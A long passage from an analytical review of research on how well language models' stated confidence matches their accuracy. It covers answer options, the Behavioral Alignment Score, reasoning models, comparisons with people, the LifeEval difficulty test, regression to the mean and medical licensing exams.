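| Names in text | GPT-3.5 | 82.7% | 95.5% | +12.8 points |

With 100 items, chance can move accuracy by almost 10 points either way, but the large gaps on math are far bigger than that. All four models were 95% to 100% confident, so the gaps come almost entirely from accuracy. GPT-4 looks well calibrated mainly because it could solve the problems.

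Differences in accuracy don't fully explain differences in overconfidence, though. GPT-4 got 92% of the sentiment items and 93% of the math problems right, but it was 13.5 points underconfident on the sentiment items and 6.8 points overconfident on the math problems. A model can evidently be underconfident on one kind of task and overconfident on another, even when it is about equally accurate on both. This is a reason for caution about any single figure for overconfidence outside software, and about the statement in Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's abstract that models are overconfident most of the time.

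### Answer options

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models with and without a list of possible answers. The hardest questions came from SimpleQA, a 2024 collection of 4,326 short factual questions. When asked who received a particular engineering award in 2010, for example, one leading model gave the wrong name with 93% confidence. The easy questions came from TriviaQA, and those of medium difficulty came from FaVIQ, which is built from questions people really ask. For the version with a list, GPT-4o-mini wrote three plausible wrong answers to go with each right one.

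| Model and questions | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Accuracy, four options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3 70B, SimpleQA | 12.7% | 0.760 | 55.8% | 0.239 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimpleQA | 4.8% | 0.810 | 44.0% | 0.361 |
| GPT-4o, FaVIQ | 56.2% | 0.315 | 81.4% | 0.036 |
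| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 89.7% | 0.071 | 95.6% | 0.083 |

Chhikara connects the improvement to the idea from psychology that inspired Tian and colleagues, that seeing alternatives reduces overconfidence. But the figures suggest that the options mostly made the questions easier, partly because a blind guess is then right a quarter of the time. If confidence was above accuracy in every bin, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so GPT-4o's mean confidence on SimpleQA was about 80% without options and 77% with them. On the same assumption, mean confidence changed by at most about 9 points for any of the nine models, and it rose for three of them. Accuracy, by contrast, rose by 38 to 45 points.

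On TriviaQA, the options made GPT-4o's calibration slightly worse. Chhikara attributes this to inflated confidence, but that can be only part of the explanation. Accuracy was 95.6% and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfident answers can contribute at most about 0.045 to the ECE of 0.083. The rest must come from underconfidence. The prompt may have encouraged underconfidence, because in the version without options, the highest confidence score in the worked examples is 91, for the capital of France.

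Providing answer options also nearly eliminated refusals. Gemma 2 9B did not attempt 33% of the SimpleQA questions without options, compared with 2% with them. Multiple-choice tests are therefore also a poor guide to how often a model will decline an open question.

### Severe errors that ECE hides

SimpleQA has remained difficult for later models. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on it, including GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and found ECE from 0.490 to 0.842. Chhikara also tested GPT-4o and found an ECE of 0.450, lower than any of these values, so the prompt or the marking made some difference. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the large models had ECE near zero. Most of the twelve date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are not evidence about the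 strongest models of 2026.

Wu and colleagues' main contribution is a new measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS). It starts from a user who accepts an answer only if the model's confidence s is at least some threshold t. A right answer earns the user 1, rejecting an answer earns 0, and accepting a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). A user with a threshold of 50% therefore loses 1 on a wrong answer, and a more cautious user with a threshold of 90% loses 9. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives each answer this score:

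score = s, if the answer is right

score = s + ln(1 − s), if the answer is wrong

If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when the stated confidence s equals p. A model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right, as with the Brier score. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer never exceeds 1, but the BAS penalty grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. A wrong answer has a BAS of −1.40 at 90% confidence, −3.62 at 99% and −5.91 at 99.9%. The penalty would be infinite at exactly 100%, so the score requires confidence below 1, and results for models that often claim certainty will depend on how close to 1 the researchers let it go.

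On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and almost the same score on a ranking measure, but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Both were far too confident, but Llama gave more wrong answers with confidence close to 100%, and raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 99% barely changes ECE. That difference is unimportant to a person who double-checks everything, but it affects how many errors get through when a program acts on any answer above a high confidence threshold.

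The worst case was GPT-4o on problems from AIME, a US math competition. It solved 11.7% of them and had a BAS of −5.06. A model with the same accuracy would score about −5.1 if it gave every answer 99.9% confidence.

The prompt again had a large effect. Asking Llama for three guesses with probabilities improved its BAS on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25. Accuracy changed little, so confidence must have fallen, unlike with Chhikara's options. Asking for three guesses gave the best BAS for all five models that Wu and colleagues compared. Having the model reflect on its answer in a second step gave mixed results, and adding that step to the three guesses made BAS worse.

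Wu and colleagues also corrected the stated numbers afterwards, using isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that level while preserving the order. ECE, which had been between 0.6 and 0.9 in most cases, fell to a few hundredths. BAS rose to 0.02 for Llama and 0.001 for GPT-4o-mini. A model that assigned zero confidence to everything would have a BAS of 0, so the correction removed the harm from overconfidence but left the confidences of little use for choosing which answers to accept.

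### Reasoning models

A model that reasons at length has more chances to notice its mistakes. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts on every measure in 33 of 36 settings. To find out why, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at successive points and asked the model for an answer and its confidence. The confidence changed as the model explored alternatives and corrected itself, and the researchers attribute the better calibration to this "slow thinking".

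*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. The reasoning models it tested often stated more than 85% confidence, particularly in wrong answers, and became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. When the models examined their own reasoning in a further step, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Part of the disagreement is again between a relative claim and an absolute one, since reasoning models can be better calibrated than ordinary models and still be overconfident. The claims about the effect of longer reasoning, however, do conflict.

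The type of question may explain some of it. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked the model for its confidence in a separate prompt that showed it the problem and its solution. Training on examples of reasoning improved calibration on tasks that demand reasoning, and reinforcement learning improved it further. On factual questions, however, the reasoning models said "I don't know" significantly less often. Zeng and colleagues call this a "reasoning tax" and report it for small models. Extra thought probably helps a model check a calculation but does little to supply a missing fact, and a long chain of plausible steps could make a guess look better founded.

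They also found that models were more confident after shorter reasoning. Easy questions should lead to both shorter reasoning and higher confidence, so this does not show that short reasoning causes confidence.

It is also unclear what stated confidence measures. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) first has a model answer and state its confidence, then lets it either commit to the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit better than it predicted whether the answer was right, and this held for reasoning models on expert-level multiple-choice questions and on free-form answers. If that is correct, a high number partly reflects the model's readiness to commit. Stated confidence was still of some use as a sign of correctness. In four of seven comparisons with reasoning models, it separated right from wrong answers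 better than a measure based on token probabilities, which had usually done better with other models.

### Confidence in words

Most replies contain no percentage, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. Tian and colleagues tested this kind of wording by having models choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They converted the phrases to probabilities in two ways. One used a survey of what 123 people take the phrases to mean, and the other used how often the model was right when it chose each phrase on a separate set of questions.

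For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the survey values gave an ECE of 0.241, better than the 0.350 for its stated numbers. The fitted values gave 0.082. GPT-4 therefore used the phrases differently from how people would understand them. The low fitted figure does not prove that the phrases separated right from wrong answers, because even a meaningless phrase looks calibrated once a researcher replaces it with the accuracy of the answers it accompanies.

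A different standard is needed when a model conveys confidence through its wording without being asked to. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) splits a reply into separate claims and rates how decisively the model expresses each one. For example, "Barack Obama is an American politician" is decisive, and "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure" is less so. A reply is faithful if the decisiveness of each claim matches the model's intrinsic confidence in it.

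*MetaFaith* (2025) applies this standard across many models, tasks and prompts, and finds that the models' wording consistently fails to reflect their uncertainty. Its remedy, which changes only how the model is used and not its training, improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Human raters preferred the resulting replies 83% of the time over those produced by simply asking the model to express uncertainty.

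Faithfulness differs from calibration. A model that firmly states a common misconception it is sure of is faithful but overconfident. An unfaithful model can even be underconfident, if it hedges every correct answer it is sure of. *MetaFaith* is good evidence that wording is an unreliable signal, but only indirect evidence of overconfidence as Barkan and colleagues measured it.

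## Tests against human judgement and controlled difficulty

A gap of 30 points between confidence and accuracy is hard to judge on its own, because people are overconfident too and the gap depends on how hard the questions are. Several teams have addressed these problems with long-established methods from psychology, either by giving people the same questions as the models or by varying the difficulty of one kind of question.

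### People and models on the same questions

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. A program took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and combined them using rules of logic. For instance, it derived that the novelist Haruki Murakami is located in Japan from the facts that he is located in Kyoto and that Kyoto is located in Japan. Five models had to answer, explain their reasoning and state the probability that they were right.

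For comparison, 545 people each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000 that the researchers had checked by hand for ambiguous wording. The payment rule paid people most for reporting their true confidence. The table gives results on this subset.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 points |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | +15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | +24 points |
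| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | +26 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | +33 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | +60 points |

GPT-4o and the people were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain why GPT-4o was 22 points more overconfident. On all 10,000 questions, overconfidence ranged from 22 points for o1 to 59 for GPT-3.5, which Sun and colleagues round to 20% and 60%. The GPT-3.5 figure deserves caution because the model was only 35% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so the model must have systematically favoured the wrong answer.

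When people were 100% sure, they got 81% right, only slightly more than the 80% given by the line that Sun and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's results. But people put their chances at exactly 50% for nearly 35% of their answers, whereas the models rarely gave a confidence far from their high averages. Much of the human advantage therefore came from people's readiness to say that they were guessing.

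Sun and colleagues excluded 43 people who had stated at least 50% confidence on five or fewer of their ten answers. Including them would lower mean human confidence by one to two points and barely change accuracy, so the exclusion does not explain the contrast.

### How a model's answer affects people

A second experiment tested whether model answers make people more overconfident. Another 1,161 people answered ten questions and stated their confidence, and could then revise both. Before revising, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, with or without the model's stated confidence, while others saw nothing new.

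| What people saw | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | +3.3, +4.0 points |
| The model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | +3.7, +8.7 points |
| The answer and the model's confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | +6.1, +14.6 points |

People became more accurate, but their confidence rose faster. Seeing the model's confidence as well as its answer did not make them significantly more accurate than seeing the answer alone, but it nearly doubled the increase in their overconfidence.

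Answers that the model gave with less than 90% confidence did the most harm. They raised people's overconfidence by 13 points, or by 16 when people also saw the model's confidence, without making them more accurate. GPT-4o is right only about 54% of the time when it states 90% confidence, according to Sun and colleagues' fitted line, yet a reader could easily take 85% or 90% as a strong recommendation.

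### Before and after answering

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies comparing people with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In the first two, which involved predicting American football results and Academy Award winners, the chatbots were quite well calibrated. ChatGPT picked 66.4% of the football winners and estimated 67.1%, while people picked 60.6% and estimated 58.7%. Gemini got an average of 6.13 out of nine awards right and estimated 6.13. The samples were small, with at most ten weeks of football and 15 runs per chatbot for the awards.

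The other three studies compare participants' confidence before and after a task. After a practice round with feedback, participants estimated how many items they would get right in the main round and, once they had finished it, how many they had got right. The main rounds consisted of 20 quick sketches to identify, 22 trivia questions with answers that are hard to look up, and 30 questions about an unnamed university. The trivia and university questions each had two options. The table converts the average counts to percentages.

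| Task | Participant | Accuracy | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 61.9% | +3.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 62.5% | +3.7 points | +17.9 points |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.7% | +45.5 points | +67.4 points |
| Trivia | People | 52.4% | −1.7 points | −8.3 points |
| Trivia | GPT-4o | 62.8% | +15.1 points | +15.5 points |
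| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.6% | +22.5 points | +30.2 points |
| Trivia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | −9.3 points | −5.0 points |
| Trivia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59.8% | +7.3 points | +2.4 points |
| University | People | 51.5% | +8.4 points | +4.2 points |
| University | GPT-4o | 54.3% | +21.3 points | +22.1 points |
| University | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.6% | +3.6 points | +11.9 points |
| University | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.3% | −1.1 points | +3.3 points |
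| University | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.0% | +13.1 points | +11.3 points |

The ChatGPT and Gemini models never became less overconfident after answering, and sometimes became much more so. In the sketch task, Gemini identified about one of 20 drawings, then estimated that it had identified 14.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. This fits the sketches but not the other two tasks, as Claude Haiku's estimates improved in both and Claude Sonnet's improved on trivia. People's estimate of their trivia score went from nearly right to 44%, below what guessing would give.

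People were also no better at discrimination in these three tasks. On trivia, the AUROC of their confidence in individual answers was 0.50, compared with 0.65 for Claude Sonnet and 0.48 for Claude Haiku. On the sketches, people and both chatbots scored between 0.74 and 0.79. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026) reports that people discriminated better than GPT-4 across several task formats, so who discriminates better probably depends on the task and the model.

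If answering inflates confidence, one remedy is to ask for confidence without asking for an answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Xu and colleagues showed a model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, then collected the answers with a separate prompt. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o's estimate was 25%, compared with 78% when it answered the questions first. Its accuracy was 36% either way, so the new prompt turned 42 points of overconfidence into 11 points of underconfidence. Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 0.06 for the new prompt, but an 11-point gap requires an ECE of at least 0.11, so the reported ECE and the averages can't both be right.

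On multiple-choice science questions, the method had a lower average ECE than asking for an answer and a confidence together. The average fell from 0.270 to 0.145 for Llama, from 0.332 to 0.138 for Claude, and from 0.232 to 0.132 for GPT-4o. (These averages are calculated from the nine results for each model, because the paper's printed averages for Claude and GPT-4o appear to be swapped.) Calibration got worse on some easy questions. On college biology, where Llama got 90% right, its ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.171. Users also can't tell from a single estimate for ten questions which of the ten to check.

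Xu and colleagues then varied whose performance the model had to estimate. The prompt asked how many questions a person called "A", described as an expert or a layman, could answer. All three models gave high estimates for an expert and low ones for a layman, although their accuracy hardly changed when they answered in those roles. The researchers treat this as a bias, but a low estimate for laymen is reasonable because they would do worse on graduate-level physics. The estimate doesn't match the model's accuracy because the model does not answer as badly as a layman would.

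A test of demographic roles is better evidence, because the model was told to estimate its own score in the role. Although the roles were irrelevant to the task, Llama and Claude became underconfident in every one, more so when the role was a woman than when it was a man. Their accuracy barely changed. GPT-4o's estimates varied little.

### Varying the difficulty

The science questions in Xu and colleagues' study came from high-school, college and expert-level tests. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on chemistry fell from 79% at high-school level to 35% at expert level. Its mean confidence fell only from about 92% to 84%, assuming that its confidence exceeded its accuracy in every confidence bin.

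Xu and colleagues conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people. That comparison is loose because people and models answered different questions. The human results came from a 2008 study by Don Moore and Paul Healy, whose questions were not available. School level is also a rough measure of what a model finds hard, since the models sometimes did better on college questions than on high-school ones.

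Michael, Moore and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% right, but in some cases they were underconfident. The table shows the published results averaged across the 11 models.

| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems from a law-school admission test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 points |
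| Judging ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 points |
| True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 points |
| Lifespan estimates (LifeEval) | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 points |
| School science | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 points |
| Reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 points |

A plain average of the six rows gives 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, so the overall figures must come from weighting or scoring the sets differently. The gap is similar, at 7 points instead of 9, but either gap would be different if the researchers had chosen more easy sets or more hard ones.

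On the logic problems, four models got at least 95% right and the other seven got 45% or less. GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86%, but it got only 36% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more confident, at 98%, but much better calibrated because it got 97% right.

These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Guessing within 20 years is easy for a man who has already reached 80, while guessing within one year is hard for someone young.

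The researchers calculate the true probability from the US Social Security Administration's actuarial tables. If the person has reached age a and the model guesses k with a margin of r years, the probability is:

P(within r years of k) = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Both depend on the person's sex. Scoring against a probability removes the luck in how long one individual lives.

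With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. This is the hard-easy effect, with the subject held constant. As an illustration, on a straight line through these two points, confidence rises by about 0.56 points for each one-point rise in the true probability, and the two are equal near 66%. The line joins two averages over 11 very different models, so it is not a fitted result.

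Those differences follow the division between reasoning models and ordinary chat models fairly closely.

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 points | 0.73 points |
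| Share of confidences that were multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Difficulty here means 100% minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. If a model ignored difficulty, its overconfidence would rise by about one point for each extra point of difficulty. Claude 3 Haiku's overconfidence rose by 0.996 points per point of difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1's rose by 0.053.

The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, so both groups guessed nearly as well as anyone could. They therefore differ in overconfidence almost entirely because they differ in confidence. That makes LifeEval a cleaner comparison than tests on which the reasoning models also get more answers right.

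Some reasoning models may have memorized the tables. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check responses for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 50% of o3's responses and just over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses or its own. Yet overconfidence in those last two models rose by only 0.18 and 0.33 points per point of difficulty, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

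The advantage did not extend to every task. When the models judged ready-made answers that the prompt presented as their own, Claude Sonnet 4 stated 96% confidence on average, but only 52% of the answers were right. This was the largest gap among the 11 models on that task. All 11 date from 2025 or earlier, so newer reasoning models could behave differently.

### Regression to the mean

Michael and colleagues explain the hard-easy effect partly as regression to the mean, citing a 1994 paper by the psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and changes in difficulty affect accuracy more directly than they affect confidence. Accuracy therefore falls further than confidence when questions get harder, which produces overconfidence, and rises further when they get easier, which produces underconfidence.

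A simple model makes this precise. Let p be the true chance of being right, m the point at which confidence matches accuracy, and b the change in confidence for each one-point change in p:

confidence = m + b(p − m) + random error

If the errors average zero, then on average:

overconfidence = (1 − b)(m − p)

In the LifeEval illustration, b is 0.56 and m is 66%. With these values, a test on which the true chance averages 40% would show about 11 points of overconfidence, and one on which it averages 90% would show about 11 points of underconfidence. A mean gap on hard questions alone therefore doesn't show that a model is overconfident in general.

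This account does not explain why the line is so high. If confidence were just a noisy estimate of accuracy, it would regress toward the average accuracy on the test, and overconfidence on hard questions would cancel underconfidence on easy ones. But the chat models were almost 14 points overconfident overall on LifeEval. On Xu and colleagues' chemistry questions, a line through GPT-4o's high-school and expert results would reach perfect calibration only at about 94% accuracy, so nearly any test a researcher chose would show overconfidence.

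Random error cannot explain the pattern in Sun and colleagues' data either. They measured how fast accuracy falls as stated confidence falls. If confidence differed from the true chance of being correct only by random error, accuracy would fall by at most 10 points for each 10-point drop in confidence. It fell by about 5 points for people, as the regression account predicts, but by 26 for GPT-4o and 28 for o1. These models' stated confidence must therefore vary much less than their true chance of being correct. In the simple model above, random error can only make the slope of accuracy against confidence shallower than 1/b, so GPT-4o's b is at most 1/2.57, or 0.39.

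Regression to the mean also doesn't explain why reasoning and chat models with equally good guesses on LifeEval differed so much in confidence, or why changing the prompt can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy. Michael and colleagues themselves think regression is only part of the explanation for overconfidence. They also point to "unknown unknowns", relevant facts that a model doesn't know it is missing.

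### Is there a Dunning-Kruger effect?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill in an area to overestimate their ability in it. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, claim to find a similar pattern in language models, as other researchers have for programming languages. They gave four models 1,500 questions from each of four tests and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The least accurate model, Kimi K2, was by far the most overconfident.

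The regression account offers a way to test this claim. If b is zero, weaker models are more overconfident only because they get more wrong. The last column below shows the gap each model would have if all four had stated their joint average confidence of 94.8%.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Overconfidence at 94.8% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 points | +13.9 points |
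| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 points | +19.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 points | +23.9 points |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 points | +71.5 points |

Assuming constant confidence predicts Kimi's gap to within a point. Confidence was also practically unrelated to accuracy across the 16 combinations of model and test, where a line fitted to accuracy and mean confidence has a slope of −0.01. Overconfidence therefore fell by about one point for each point of accuracy gained. This pattern could appear even if low skill did not impair the models' self-assessment.

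If it had, weaker models should also have been worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.10 for Kimi and 0.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the four.

The data also have problems. Kimi got 3.9% right on trivia and 6.6% on HellaSwag, a four-option test where guessing would give 25%. Ghosh and Panday do not explain these scores, which look more like a fault in the answer format or the marking than a lack of knowledge. Without Kimi, the pattern disappears, because the model with the middle accuracy has the smallest gap. Ghosh and Panday also cite a standard deviation of 41 in Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence as evidence that it adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the question. But its confidence averaged 86, and numbers between 0 and 100 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above about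 35.

Sun and colleagues use the term "Dunning-Kruger effect" differently from Ghosh and Panday, who attribute the effect to the weakest models. Sun and colleagues mean that the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy widens as its confidence falls. They found this effect strongest in GPT-4o and o1, which were among their most accurate models. Because accuracy falls so steeply, even a small drop in confidence is informative to a user who knows, for example, that GPT-4o is right about half the time when it states 90% confidence.

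## Medicine, law and forecasting

A confident mistake about a diagnosis or a statute can do more harm than one about trivia, so researchers have repeated the tests with professional questions. Many found that models again gave high, round numbers for their confidence. But some models were close to calibrated or even underconfident, and the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy seems to depend partly on how the researchers asked for confidence.

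### Medical exams

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties, along with two rewordings of each. The models had to divide 100% among the four answer options.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
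|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 points | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 points | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7% | 68.5% | −3.2 points | 68.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 points | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 points | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama OpenBio | 59.2% | 77.9% | +18.7 points | 77.7% | 78.1% |
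| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | +27.4 points | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 points | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 50.6% | 84.3% | +33.7 points | 85.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 points | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | +31.6 points | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 points | 74.4% | 76.4% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 14 points, but five of the 12 models had a mean confidence at or below their accuracy. The less accurate models also tended to be more confident, so weak and strong models differed more in overconfidence than in accuracy.

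The models' confidence differed between right and wrong answers by less than two points on average, and by at most 5.9 points, for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o's confidence differed by 5.4 points, which is small compared with its spread of about 15 points within each group. If confidence followed a bell curve in both groups, GPT-4o's AUROC would be roughly 0.60. So although GPT-4o was underconfident on average, its confidence gave users little help in finding its mistakes.

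On other exams, too, models were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. According to *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, GPT-4o gave a confidence score of 8 or more to 165 of its 166 right answers and to 67 of its 71 wrong ones. An early test, *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, had models rate their confidence on a five-point scale. One model's ratings averaged 4.79 when it was right and 4.69 when it was wrong.

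In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) put 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam to nine models available in 2024. They asked for confidence as a single number from 0 to 100, rather than split between the answer options as in Omar and colleagues' test. Every model's typical rating was between 90 and 100, while accuracy ranged from 56.5% for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini to 89% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's confidence had averaged only 63% in Omar and colleagues' test. The questions there were harder for it, but its accuracy was only 15 points lower, while its confidence was lower by about 27 points or more. Having to split confidence between the options probably lowered it, much as asking for several guesses did on general questions.

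Bentegeac and colleagues also recorded the probability each model gave its answer letter (its token probability). This separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70. When they split GPT-4o's answers at the best cutoff for stated confidence, it was right on 95% of those above the cutoff and 79% of those below. With the best cutoff for token probability, the figures were 98% and 66%. They chose these cutoffs on the same questions they used to test them, so the split would probably be less clean on new ones. The advantage also isn't universal, since on exam questions from mainland China the AUROC of token probability was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for the smaller Llama model.

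Better ranking did not make the probabilities accurate. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.10 for stated confidence and 0.09 for token probability. Assigning every answer 89% confidence, GPT-4o's overall accuracy, would score 0.098, so neither measure did much better than that.

### Newer models on medical questions

The results for 2025 models are better, mostly because the models make fewer mistakes. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions. Each model answered with an explanation, then rated its certainty in a separate prompt. Boie and colleagues took this prompt from a 2025 study by Savage and colleagues on measures of uncertainty in diagnosis and treatment, which they also cite as earlier evidence of overconfidence.

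Accuracy and ECE in the table are averages over the specialties. The last column is each model's error rate, which is the ECE it would have if it gave every answer 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE at constant 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
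| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Gemini 2.5's ECE is almost exactly what it would be if the model were always certain. Boie and colleagues describe the model as overconfident, and if its confidence exceeded its accuracy throughout, that confidence must have averaged nearly 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ECE is about half what it would be if the model were always certain, so its ratings did carry information. Small samples also inflate ECE. With 100 questions in a specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer 90% confidence would still have an average ECE of about 0.024 by chance.

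Calibration varied by specialty. Mean expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. The models were also most accurate on skin and least accurate on preventive medicine, so the difference in calibration may have more to do with difficulty than with the specialties themselves. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty.

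### Exams and clinical practice

A medical exam question supplies the relevant findings and lists the possible answers, one of which the examiners accept, whereas a doctor has to decide which findings to look for, and the right answer may remain uncertain. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point in its subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before any test result comes in, and a model can assign 90% probability to one answer letter on an exam without having a good estimate of that chance.

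Models do much worse on material closer to practice. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested them on MIMIC, a database of hospital records. Without extra training, they diagnosed about 20% of cases correctly, and the best scored only 0.057 for how accurately it recognized when a diagnosis was uncertain. Further training on the task raised that model's score to 0.658, so the initial score may have been low partly because the model had not learned what the task required. The score does not measure calibration, because it does not compare a probability with a frequency.

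Overconfidence depends on the questions asked, even among written problems. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. The strongest models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were more overconfident still.

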